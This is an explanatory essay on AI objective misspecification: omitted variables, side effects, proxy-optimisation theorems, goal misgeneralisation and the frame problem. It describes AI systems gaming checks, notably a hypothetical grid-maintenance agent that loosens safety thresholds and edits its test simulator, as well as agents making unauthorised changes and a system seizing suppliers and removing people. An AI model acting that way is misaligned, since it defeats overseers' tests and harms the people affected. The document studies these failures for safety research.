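# Specifying objectives when the relevant variables are discovered only through failure

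## What it means for an objective to leave out a variable

In artificial intelligence, an objective is the reward function, together with any constraints, that designers build or train a system to satisfy. Designers nearly always care about more than they write down. The true objective is what the designer would want with full information, whether or not anyone has written it down. The proxy is the objective the system receives in its place. An unlisted variable is a feature of the world that affects the true objective but does not appear in the proxy. Designers discover many of these variables only after something fails.

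*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an early research agenda for the field, gives the usual illustration. An office robot earns reward for a task such as cleaning a room or moving a box across it, and a vase stands in the quickest route. Because the reward does not depend on whether the vase breaks, the robot will probably knock it over. The breakage is a side effect, meaning a change that the system causes and that its task did not require. A designer who thinks of the vase beforehand can add a penalty for breaking it, but that penalty does not cover the electrical socket the robot might short out or the wall it might damage. Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could identify and penalise every such disruption.

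*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) mentions a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and continued its cleaning cycle, smearing the mess around the house. In Gizmodo's *Creators of the Roomba Admit That It Smears Shit Around*, another owner said this had happened between five and ten times in two years.

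Language-model agents that do office work with software tools have the same problem. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test of 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. In 15.2 per cent of the 2,211 runs, the model made a change the user had not authorised, such as commenting on an internal incident ticket when asked only to answer a customer. The rate was 12.8 per cent among runs that achieved the user's goal, which an ordinary test of task completion would have passed. This includes deliberately ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a question first and any change counted as a violation. Among successful runs on unambiguous tasks, the rate was 4.1 per cent. The models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, have since had successors, so the exact rates are already dated.

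### States, actions and rewards

A few terms make the problem precise. A state is a description of the situation at one moment: where the robot is, where the boxes are, whether the vase is standing. An action is something the system can do in that state. A policy is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each possible action. A feature is a measurable aspect of what happens, such as the number of boxes delivered or the seconds spent. A reward function turns what happens into a number, and a common way to build one, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, adopt, is to add up features with a weight on each. The expected reward of a policy π is then

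J(π) = E[w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₖφₖ]

where each φ is the total of one feature over a run, each w is the weight that the designer gave it, and E stands for the average over all the runs that the policy might produce, since chance plays a part. Training or planning searches for the policy with the highest J. A constraint works differently. It is a condition that the policy must meet whatever the reward, for instance "never enter the server room".

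Suppose the robot earns 10 points for delivering the box and loses 1 point per second. Going through the vase takes six seconds and scores 4, while going round it takes eight and scores 2. The sum contains no φ for the vase, so breaking it doesn't lower the score, and the robot takes the faster route. Amodei and colleagues described such an objective as one that may "implicitly express indifference" to everything outside it. Even a tiny gain on the task then justifies a large loss elsewhere. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that endlessly optimising a partial reward can drive the overall result arbitrarily low.

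### Three ways for a variable to go missing

Lawyers and economists have long known a version of this problem. A complete contract would settle what each party must do in every circumstance, and in practice nobody can write one. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare the reasons for gaps in contracts with the reasons for gaps in rewards: people cannot think of everything, working out and writing down each case takes effort, and some things are hard to describe or measure. They conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, which have far too many possible outputs to go through one by one. A designer's options for dealing with a particular gap depend on what the designer knew.

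Designers sometimes leave out a variable they know about. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) lists eight things that contribute to the value of a drive: progress to the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on the world outside. Miles per collision, a common metric for self-driving cars, covers two of them. A reward function may include progress but omit comfort, and the resulting car may accelerate and brake harshly. Designers usually know from riding in cars that comfort matters, but passenger surveys are biased and intrusive, and it is unclear exactly what a score for "passenger experience" should measure.

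Leaving a variable out on purpose can be sensible. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite an argument by the economists Holmström and Milgrom about teachers' pay. Tying pay to test scores, which are easy to measure, draws teachers' effort towards test preparation and away from skills that are hard to measure, such as creative problem-solving. A school may therefore do better with a fixed salary.

Other omissions are oversights. In an example from Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, an engineer called Alice builds a robot that must reach a target across what she expects to be grass and dirt. She rewards speed and discourages driving on grass, but the robot then encounters lava, which she would have penalised if she had thought of it. Her tests could not have revealed the omission, because in surroundings without lava, a reward that penalised lava and one that ignored it would have produced the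 same behaviour. Something similar happened in South Korea, where a robot vacuum cleaner classed the hair of a woman asleep on the floor as dust and caught it. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that the hazard emerged only after the product reached Asia.

Some variables could not have been included in an objective because the concept or the measurement did not yet exist. In *The next generation of refrigerants I*, the engineering consultant James Calm describes how Thomas Midgley and two associates searched in 1928 for a better refrigerant. Almost all the fluids then in use were flammable, toxic or both, and accidents were common. Midgley's group worked through the periodic table for compounds with the right boiling point that were also stable, non-toxic and non-flammable, and arrived at the chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs. Commercial production began in 1931. None of the criteria concerned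 the ozone layer, and more care would not have changed the choice, because nobody had yet connected such compounds with ozone. A second review by Calm, *Refrigerant transitions…again*, places ozone protection among the selection criteria only from the 1990s, some sixty years later.

Risk analysts make similar distinctions. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, divides extreme surprises into events unknown to everyone, events unknown to the analysts but known to others, and events the analysts had considered but judged too unlikely to matter. These categories don't match gaps in objectives exactly, because designers also leave out variables they consider important for reasons of cost. But Aven's scheme shows that ignorance is always relative to a person or group. For example, a design team did not know that people sleep on floors,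 though almost everyone in Korea did. Some variables also fall between categories. Passenger experience is a familiar idea without a settled measure, so it lies somewhere between the variables designers neglect and those they cannot yet write down.

### Wrong weights and wrongly learned goals

A variable can appear in the proxy and still count for too little or too much. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) call this misweighting in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, and they compare it with omission in a simulated epidemic where a system tightens or loosens social-distancing rules. The true reward balances economic, health and political costs. One proxy gave health costs too little weight, and another ignored political cost. As the researchers trained larger models, the true reward dropped sharply under the proxy that ignored political cost but did not drop under the one that underweighted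 health. The larger model trained without political cost imposed restrictions before hospitals showed signs of strain. Acting early kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but it would have been hard to defend to the public.

Wrong weights can also do harm. In the same study, one of the nine proxies penalised lane changes in traffic too lightly, and it also lowered the true reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* reports a starker case, in which seven of nine published reward functions for self-driving cars gave a higher score to a trip that ends in a crash halfway than to leaving the car parked. Collisions are a well-known variable in that field, but these seven functions gave them too little weight relative to the rewards for driving.

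The two faults differ most in how a designer can repair them. A wrong weight applies to a quantity the system already tracks, so the designer can look at the collision count, for example, and raise the penalty. When a variable has been left out, the designer has no such count to check. Some cases fall in between. Pan and colleagues describe a city that tries to limit congestion but monitors traffic speed only on highways, and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

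A separate fault arises when the proxy is right but the system learns something else. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order. During training, an expert bot led the way, and the agent earned reward by following it. When the researchers substituted a bot that took the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too and was penalised repeatedly, although it would have scored better by doing nothing. The reward was correct throughout, but the agent had learned to follow its partner. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of a game in which only a coin earns reward. The coin had always been at the end of the level, and when it was moved, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

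One way to tell these faults apart is to score the bad behaviour with the objective as written. A low score means the learning failed, while a high score means the objective is at fault, either because a weight is wrong or because a variable is missing. The learning and the objective can both be faulty in the same system, but they need different fixes. More varied training can correct a learning failure, but it will not stop an agent from breaking a vase if the objective doesn't penalise breaking it. Shah and colleagues had another agent that kept hoarding shields after all the monsters in its small world were gone, because its short training episodes had nearly always contained monsters. Longer episodes with monster-free stretches solved the problem.

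### Why constraints have the same gap

A constraint added to a simple reward forbids only the harms it names, so "do not break vases" leaves the socket and the wall unprotected. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, starts from the observation that people who set a goal usually want it achieved subject to implicit safety constraints, which nobody has written out.

Human workers manage with incomplete instructions because other rules also apply to them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a mover whose contract pays per box and does not mention vases. She still walks round the vase, because her contract has further terms implied by law and custom, and if she breaks the vase she may have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. The robot has only its reward and whatever constraints its designer thought to add.

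A safeguard in an objective can fail because the objective lacks another safeguard. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that maintains a power grid's software. Its proxy objective depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests of performance and risk. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It also modifies the simulator so that the code keeps passing the tests. The tests were meant to guard against changes like the loosened thresholds, but the objective included nothing to prevent tampering with the tests themselves.

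Designers can also list the changes they permit instead of those they prohibit. The benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough* specifies the changes the user authorised for each task and counts any other change as a violation. This improves on a list of prohibitions because it covers changes nobody foresaw. But it depends on an environment of email, calendar and ticket records, where software can log every change. Even there, the benchmark's designers had to add an allowance for routine bookkeeping, and their check detects whether a change was authorised but doesn't measure the harm it did. A robot in an office alters its surroundings with every movement. A complete list of permitted changes would have to include dents in the carpet, and leaving such changes out would keep the robot from working.

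Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually patch an objective against a particular failure once they have identified it, but worry that there are too many possible failures to list beforehand. How much weight this worry deserves depends on the kind of omission. If designers already know about the variable, the obstacles to including it are cost and measurement. If they have overlooked it, they might find it by searching more widely or talking to people who live differently. But no search through existing concepts would have found a variable like ozone depletion in 1928. Any protection in such a case would have to work without naming what it protects, as penalties on a system's overall impact attempt to do.

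## How optimisation pushes omitted variables to extremes

When a designer leaves a variable out of an objective, the objective doesn't reward the system for protecting that variable, and the system may score higher by using it up. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system optimising a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

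The claim is most plausible when the objective asks for as much as possible of something. A post on the AI Alignment Forum, *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, considers a more modest objective. A system that must maximise widget production gains by taking over the whole industry, but one that must produce exactly 15 widgets seems to need only a well-run factory. The trouble is that output fluctuates. If v is the output and the score is −(v − 15)², the average score is

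E[−(v − 15)²] = −Var(v) − (E[v] − 15)²

Ordinary management can bring average output to 15, but the variance, Var(v), still lowers the score. The system can therefore gain by building spare capacity, taking control of its suppliers and removing people who might interrupt production. A moderate target can still reward extreme behaviour, but the reward may be tiny. If the variance is already down to 1, perfect control adds only one point, and even a small penalty for resource use would cancel it.

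### A model with a shared budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell formalise Russell's observation. In their model, the state of the world is a list of L numbers, called attributes, each measuring something the designer cares about. The true objective is a utility function U that rises whenever any attribute rises. The proxy depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and rises with each of those.

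Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take. The attributes also share a budget, set by a cost function C that rises whenever any attribute rises. Only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are feasible, so once C(s) reaches 0, raising one attribute requires lowering another. The system changes the state gradually and, given enough time, raises the proxy as high as the feasible states allow.

Their Theorem 1 shows that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. If any omitted attribute were still above its floor, the system could lower it slightly, which would free some of the budget without changing the proxy. The system could then spend that budget on a listed attribute and raise the proxy. The supposed final state would therefore not be the best available, so the process could not have settled there.

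Theorem 1 shows where the omitted attributes end up, but not how much that matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the final state may not be suboptimal. If the floor is tolerable, the gains elsewhere may justify reaching it.

### A recommender system in numbers

Their example is a system that ranks posts or videos for users. The designer cares about four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and screen space. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the proxy is the sum of those two.

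Suppose the floor of every attribute is zero and the system starts from a simple chronological ranking, with little revenue or engagement but plenty of diversity and well-being. One path it could take, spending the whole budget at every point, is this:

| Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
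| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy raises utility at first because revenue and engagement start so low. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain why it later lowers utility in terms of sensitivity, the utility that an attribute yields per unit of budget. In this example, the sensitivity of an attribute with value s is 1/(2s). At the start it is 1/2 for revenue and 1/14 for diversity, so moving budget from diversity to revenue raises utility. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all the sensitivities are equal, and moving any more budget from the omitted attributes to the proxy lowers utility. The last step in the table adds about 0.14 to the proxy and takes 2 from the omitted attributes.

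Utility ends only 1.9 points below where it began, and further optimisation cannot lower it because diversity and well-being have already reached zero. Listing more attributes in the proxy raises the final utility from 10 with revenue alone to 17.3 with three attributes, which is better than the start.

Lower floors would not make this example worse, because the budget counts the square of each attribute. An attribute at −3 uses as much of the budget as one at 3, so the system gains nothing by pushing diversity below zero. Losses can be unlimited only if reducing an omitted attribute always frees some of the budget, however low the attribute already is.

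### When losses have no limit

The philosopher Sven Neth uses an example with such a budget in *Against Proxy Optimization*. Utility is the sum of happiness x and beauty y, the budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy is happiness alone. The system starts at (3, 3), with utility 6. If beauty has a floor of zero, the system ends with happiness at 4.25, beauty at zero and utility at 4.25. A lower floor makes the result worse, because the system keeps giving up beauty for tiny gains in happiness. With a floor of −10, happiness ends at 4.32 and utility at −5.7. With a floor of −100, happiness is still 4.32 to two decimal places, but utility falls to −95.7.

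The general condition in Theorem 2 is that, for every level of utility, the set of states that are within budget and at least that good is compact, which here means that it includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Roughly, anyone who changes the world far enough in any direction either exceeds the budget or brings utility below that level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under this condition, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings utility down to any given level, however low, provided that the minimum value of an omitted attribute is low enough.

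The proof extends the argument for Theorem 1. For any level of utility, such as −1,000, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact, so one of them has the highest proxy score. From that state, the system can lower an omitted attribute, if the floor allows, and use the freed budget to raise a listed one. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state in the set, so its utility must be below −1,000. A system that optimises completely will eventually exceed the set's highest proxy score and stay above it, so utility will stay below −1,000.

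Compactness holds, for example, when returns diminish strongly enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if utility and cost are both sums of separate terms, and raising an attribute always costs at least some minimum amount, then it is sufficient for the sensitivity of every attribute to fall towards zero as the attribute grows. Without diminishing returns, an incomplete proxy can be harmless. In another of Neth's examples, the budget is x + y ≤ 5, utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Moving a unit of budget from x to y always adds one point of utility, so the proxy and the true objective have the same best state.

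### Objections to the conditions

Neth objects that Theorem 2 shows only that proxy optimisation would do harm if floors were low enough, and in actual cases they might not be. In the happiness and beauty example with a floor of zero, a system that starts at (2, 2) improves slightly, from utility 4 to 4.25. The objection is correct, and it limits what one can conclude from "arbitrarily low", because each degree of harm requires a floor deep enough to permit it. Whether floors are that deep depends on the variable. Content diversity in a feed cannot fall below a single repeated post, but the floor for a community's well-being is much harder to locate.

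Neth also argues that compactness excludes reasonable true objectives. If there is a limit to how bad things can get, every feasible state is at least as good as that limit, so the set of states at least that good extends to infinity and compactness fails. To show that the proxy can still do the same kind of damage, Neth passes the sum of happiness and beauty through an S-shaped function that keeps utility between 0 and 1. The new function ranks all states exactly as the sum does, and the system still drives beauty to its floor.

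Neth instead assumes that in the best feasible states, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that optimising the proxy does not lead to the best state. This conclusion is weaker than unlimited loss, but it needs no assumption about infinitely bad states and probably fits more real cases.

Both theorems also assume that attributes compete. The cost function rises with every attribute, so the system can free resources for the listed attributes by lowering an omitted one. Many variables don't compete in this way. The robot that broke the vase saved two seconds by doing so, but a vase in a far corner would have been safe because breaking it would have saved no time. Some omitted variables even support the listed ones. If users abandon a feed that makes them miserable, a system that maximises revenue over several years has some reason to preserve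 their well-being. Accidental harm also falls outside the model. The robot vacuum cleaner that smeared faeces around a house didn't clean any better as a result; its objective just gave it no reason to avoid the mess.

### How much optimisation it takes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the system optimises its proxy completely, at least in the limit. As Neth notes, we cannot tell from such results how soon the damage occurs. In the recommender example, utility is above its starting level until the proxy reaches 14, or 99 per cent of its maximum, so a system that stopped before then would have done some good.

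Harm can also begin at once. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that controls two switches at a railway junction. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last of which causes a crash. The proxy agrees on the first three but gives the crash a score of 1. One of the paper's models of optimisation multiplies the initial probability of each setting by eᵏᵍ, where g is the setting's proxy score and k is the system's optimising power, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If all four settings are equally likely at first, the average value to people is 0.5. It falls to 0.26 at k = 10, with a 70 per cent chance of a crash, and to 0.006 at k = 50.

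*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that the assumption of complete optimisation fails in all realistic settings, because of errors in approximation, estimation and optimisation. It still concludes that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation, since strong optimisation of a flawed proxy could lead to a loss of control. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that designers often stop training early and then deploy a system with fixed parameters, which is not explicitly optimising an objective while in use. They leave open whether such a system behaves as if it were.

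Still, true utility can rise and then fall without optimisation reaching the limit. Neth points to experiments in which Gao and colleagues trained systems against a simplified reward model and saw a similar rise and fall. The theorems are best read as describing the direction in which optimisation pushes a system, and experiments are needed to find out how far a given system moves that way.

### Listing every attribute with the wrong trade-offs

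If a designer listed all L attributes, neither of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems would apply, but optimisation could still cause harm. Cross and colleagues study proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but trade the attributes off at different rates than people do. Optimising such a proxy leads to a state in which no attribute can rise without another falling. They prove that, when the feasible states are bounded, any state of this kind can result from optimising some such proxy, including the one people like least.

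Giving a variable a token weight offers very little protection. In the recommender example, a proxy could include all four attributes but give revenue 100 times the weight of each of the others. The system would then end near (10, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), with a utility of about 10.3, which is worse than the 14.1 that resulted from leaving out diversity and well-being and weighting the other two equally.

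In the same paper, Cross and colleagues show that a proxy can pass an arbitrarily strict test against human judgement and still give its highest score to the state people consider worst. The test checks that the proxy and human judgement rarely differ by more than a small tolerance on sampled situations. To construct such a proxy, they take the true value function and add a spike at the worst state, so narrow that sampling almost never hits it.

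They admit that this proxy is not a natural one, and that they have shown only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal account of the research, explains why it is hard to assign a probability. A common approach is to treat simpler functions as more likely, but simplicity depends on the language used to describe them, and choosing a different language can make catastrophe as probable or improbable as one likes. According to the same account, it would work to require the proxy to be close to the true value in every state. If the two never differed by more than 0.05, the state that scored highest on the proxy would have a true value within 0.1 of the best. But the account describes this as infeasible to guarantee, since a change in a single state can break it.

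### What counts as catastrophic

A result can be worse than doing nothing without being a disaster. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose a scale with two reference points. The baseline value is what the designer can expect if nobody deploys the system. The orthogonal value is what the designer can expect from a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences. In the computer game Minecraft, where players build cities out of blocks, it might be the value of a world in which every block is random. For a number η between 0 and 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if

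V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value)

At η = 1 the system has destroyed everything that made the existing world better than an arbitrary one. A robot that knocks over a vase reduces utility below the baseline, but only slightly on this scale. The recommender's final loss is also small by this measure. With a baseline of 16 and, for illustration, an orthogonal value of zero, utility falls about 12 per cent of the way from the baseline to zero.

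Cross and colleagues use a harsher standard, reserving the unqualified word "catastrophic" for the lowest possible value. Marklund and colleagues object that a malicious system would aim for this, whereas the usual concern is a system that does damage while pursuing something else. An early version of their own paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, measured disaster against the performance of a highly capable agent that optimises a goal unrelated to human preferences. They now call that definition problematic because it is not obvious what such an agent would do.

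### How much information a safe objective must carry

The same three researchers had used that earlier definition to put a number on their worry that designers can patch single failures but cannot exclude them all beforehand. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues ask how much a proxy must convey about the true objective if a highly capable system is to optimise it safely. They measure this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Their Theorem 1 sets a minimum:

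I ≥ (1/p) × [t log₂(t/q) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − q))]

Here I is the information the proxy carries about the true objective, and t is the safety threshold, the average true reward below which performance counts as catastrophic. The uninformed term q is close to the average true reward from optimising an unrelated goal, plus an allowance for how much that reward varies. An outcome's attainability is the chance that a capable system could bring it about, averaged over the environments the system might face, and p is the highest attainability of any outcome.

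The expression in square brackets is the information the designer needs to choose well once. With t = 0.5 and q = 0.01, it comes to about 2.3 bits. The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes the system will be able to reach. Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified case in which all outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups, only one of which will be reachable. The designer must fix the proxy before learning which one, so the proxy's top choice in every group has to be good enough on average. If rewards in one group give no information about rewards in another, the designer needs about 2.3 bits for each of the million groups.

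| Highest attainability | Minimum information | As a file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 2,300 bits | 290 bytes |
| 1 in a million | 2.3 million bits | 290 kilobytes |
| 1 in a trillion | 2.3 trillion bits | 290 gigabytes |

The conclusion depends heavily on p. A person's choice of the better of two outputs conveys at most one bit. Collecting 2.3 million such choices would be a large but feasible project, while 2.3 trillion would take nearly 300 from every person alive. The uninformed term matters far less because it enters through a logarithm. Reducing q from 0.01 to one in a million raises the number of bits required per choice only from 2.3 to 9.

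Marklund and colleagues don't measure attainability. For a coding agent, they suggest a designer might need a contingency plan covering millions or billions of outcomes. At 2.3 bits each, a billion outcomes would require only about 290 megabytes. They reach a prohibitive total by supposing that a single outcome, such as a full record of future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes to specify. But the expression in brackets counts only the bits needed to single out some safe outcome, which depends on how rare safe outcomes are. To reach one terabyte at the same threshold, q would have to be about 1 in 2 to the power of 16 trillion. This is conceivable if an outcome is a complete record and nearly all possible records are gibberish, but that is an assumption about the world that doesn't follow from the theorem.

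### Whether good outcomes resemble one another

Theorem 1 assumes that the reward of each outcome is independent of every other, so learning that a blackout in one city is bad would reveal nothing about a blackout in the next. Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and relax the assumption in Theorem 2. They divide outcomes into cells, so that all outcomes in a cell have the same reward and different cells have independent rewards. The bound keeps the same form, except that p becomes the chance that the system can reach a cell.

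Marklund and colleagues argue that this need not weaken the bound much, because similar outcomes are likely to be about equally attainable. Reaching some outcome in a large cell can be easier than reaching a particular one. But in the extreme case where each action leads to a definite result and the outcomes in a cell are either all reachable or all unreachable, the cell is no easier to reach than a single outcome, and the bound is as large as before.

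At the opposite extreme, suppose that each cell contains a million outcomes and that each outcome has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being reachable. The chance that at least one is reachable is then about 63 per cent, and the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to less than 4. Real cases lie in between. "The power grid runs normally next year" covers a vast number of detailed histories, and an obstacle that rules out one of them often leaves others open, but a region-wide fuel shortage might rule out nearly all of them together. The argument for a prohibitive bound therefore holds only if obstacles like the fuel shortage are common, and Marklund and colleagues give no evidence about how common they are.

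The theorem also requires that the range of results a system can reach be unrelated to what the designer wants. This assumption is questionable in places that people have built for their own purposes, where safety equipment exists to keep certain results out of reach. The bound covers only objectives that score outcomes, so it doesn't apply to a system trained to imitate human actions.

Much of the specification is needed only because the designer must fix the proxy in advance. In the case with a million groups, the minimum would fall from 2.3 million bits to 2.3 if the designer could wait to learn which group was reachable. Updating the objective during use could therefore greatly reduce the specification needed, provided the designer learns what the system can reach before it does something irreversible.

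## The frame problem and whether effects can be listed in advance

A designer who has to fix an objective in advance might try to list everything the system's actions could change, then decide which changes matter. Early AI researchers attempted the first step for a different purpose. They wanted programs that planned by logical proof, which needs a premise for every fact it relies on. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) worked through a plan in which one person looks up another's telephone number and calls them. To complete the proof, they had to assume that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number in the phone book. Longer plans would need a great many such assumptions, a difficulty McCarthy and Hayes called the frame problem.

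### Stating what stays the same

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules:

- After Paint(x, c), object x has colour c.
- After Move(x, p), object x is at position p.

Suppose that object A is red and in the house, and that a robot paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that A is now blue and in the garden. The two rules prove only that it is in the garden, because they leave open the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. Two more rules close the gap:

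- If x has colour c, it still has colour c after Move(x, p).
- If x is at position p, it is still at position p after Paint(x, c).

Frame axioms are rules that state what an action doesn't change. Most actions leave most properties alone, so a world with M actions and N properties requires almost M × N frame axioms. If a robot has 100 actions and each changes five out of 1,000 properties, its programmers need 500 rules about what changes and 99,500 about what doesn't.

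McCarthy and Hayes suggested listing only the changes and presuming that everything else stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this default the common sense law of inertia. Classical logic cannot express it, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Suppose a programmer states that moving an object never changes its colour, and later thinks of moving an object into a pot of paint. Adding that case produces a contradiction, and the only way to avoid it is to write every exception into the original rule. A default has to let the program conclude that the colour stays the same, then withdraw that conclusion when the pot is added to the stated facts. Logicians call systems that allow this non-monotonic. McCarthy developed one of them, circumscription, in which a program assumes that the only exceptions are those the stated facts require.

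Hanks and McDermott, in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, showed that nonmonotonic logics could fail on a simple story, the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a living target. The intended conclusion is that the gun stays loaded during the wait and the target dies. In a second possible history, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and the target survives. Apart from the loading, which both histories share, each contains one exception to the default that facts persist. In the first the target stops being alive, and in the second the gun stops being loaded. Minimizing exceptions therefore doesn't rule out either history, and a logic that does only this supports only the conclusion that one of the two occurred. Hanks and McDermott found the same weakness in each of the logics they used.

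Later researchers fixed this. *Reasoning about Action* (2011) credits Baker with successfully modifying circumscription in 1989. Another solution, which *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics* (2012) attributes to Reiter, uses one formula for each property, covering every action that can change it. This reduces the number of formulas from almost M × N to N. For example, an object has colour c after an action if the action painted it that colour, or if it already had colour c and the action didn't paint it a different one. The gun in the Yale story stays loaded because waiting isn't one of the actions that unload a gun. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as more or less solved, and it no longer troubles people who build logic-based programs.

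These solutions shorten the list of things that stay the same, but someone still has to list the things that change. *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* describes a solution as a procedure that generates the frame axioms, and the procedure assumes that someone has already listed every action that can affect each property. If the list for a property omits an action, the program will infer that the action leaves that property unchanged.

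### Indirect effects and endless preconditions

The list of changes is hard to complete because actions have indirect effects. In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1984) gives the example of making a midnight snack. If a program's rule for carrying a plate of turkey to the table mentions only the plate, the turkey is still in the kitchen in the program's model of the result. Logicians call the task of deriving such effects the ramification problem. A programmer can add a general law that whatever rests on a plate moves with it, but Dennett warns that such patches tend to create new difficulties. For instance, the law is false when the plate tips, so the programmer needs another law for tipping.

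A third difficulty is listing the conditions under which an action works. McCarthy (1980), in *Missionaries and Cannibals*, takes an old puzzle in which six people must cross a river in a rowboat that seats two. McCarthy imagines posing it to someone who proposes walking to a bridge half a mile upstream, since the puzzle doesn't say there is no bridge. When you rule out bridges, they propose a helicopter. When you finally tell them the answer, they object that the boat might leak or have no oars, and after you have dealt with that, they bring up a sea monster. McCarthy named this the qualification problem. McCarthy and Hayes had already raised a version of it in the telephone example, where they noted that the page might be torn out of the book, the caller might be blind, or the telephone system might be out of order, and that one could go on thinking of difficulties for as long as one liked.

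McCarthy's remedy is another default, that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it. The program then conjectures that nothing does. This is safe in a puzzle, because puzzles by convention mention everything that matters. McCarthy pointed out that someone on a real riverbank should treat the same conclusion as a hypothesis. McCarthy also did not think probabilities would remove the need for the default, because people settle on the normal reading of the puzzle before sea monsters occur to them and so never give sea monsters a probability.

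The qualification problem also limits the solutions to the frame problem. According to *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics*, it is essentially impossible to state every way something in a real situation could change or fail to change. The paper also observes that programs built on these defaults nevertheless produce plans that people find reasonable. That may be enough for everyday planning, but it is less reassuring for safety, because a plan can look reasonable to its designers when they have all overlooked the same thing.

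### Dennett's robots and the problem of relevance

Philosophers took over the name "frame problem" for the broader question of how anyone considers what is relevant to a decision without first considering everything else. Dennett introduced it with a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb, so it pulls the wagon out. The bomb is also on the wagon. R1 has this fact in memory but doesn't infer that the bomb will come out with the wagon.

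Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the consequences of a plan before acting. R1D1 proves that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb goes off while it is working on a proof about how often the wheels will turn. The third robot, R2D1, sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant. It sits outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant consequences to a list of things to ignore, until the bomb explodes.

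More knowledge would not have saved R1D1, the second robot. Dennett supposes that it has a correct probability for every effect of its actions, including a 0.997 probability that the bomb stays on the wagon. R1D1 still has to find that number in time among a vast collection of others, such as the chance that the door opens inwards or that there are no elephants in the room.

Most programs of the period updated only the facts that an action directly concerned. This is fast, but a robot that works this way will lose track of the spoon in the cup, and it would have made R1's mistake with the bomb. Giving the robot rules about relevance would be an improvement, but those rules have to depend on the task. A robot that takes out a cup to make tea needs to know that the cup can now hold tea, while one that is cleaning the cupboard needs to know that the shelf underneath is now exposed. According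 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus saw a regress here, because a program must pick out the relevant features of a scene to recognise its context, but needs a wider context to know which features are relevant.

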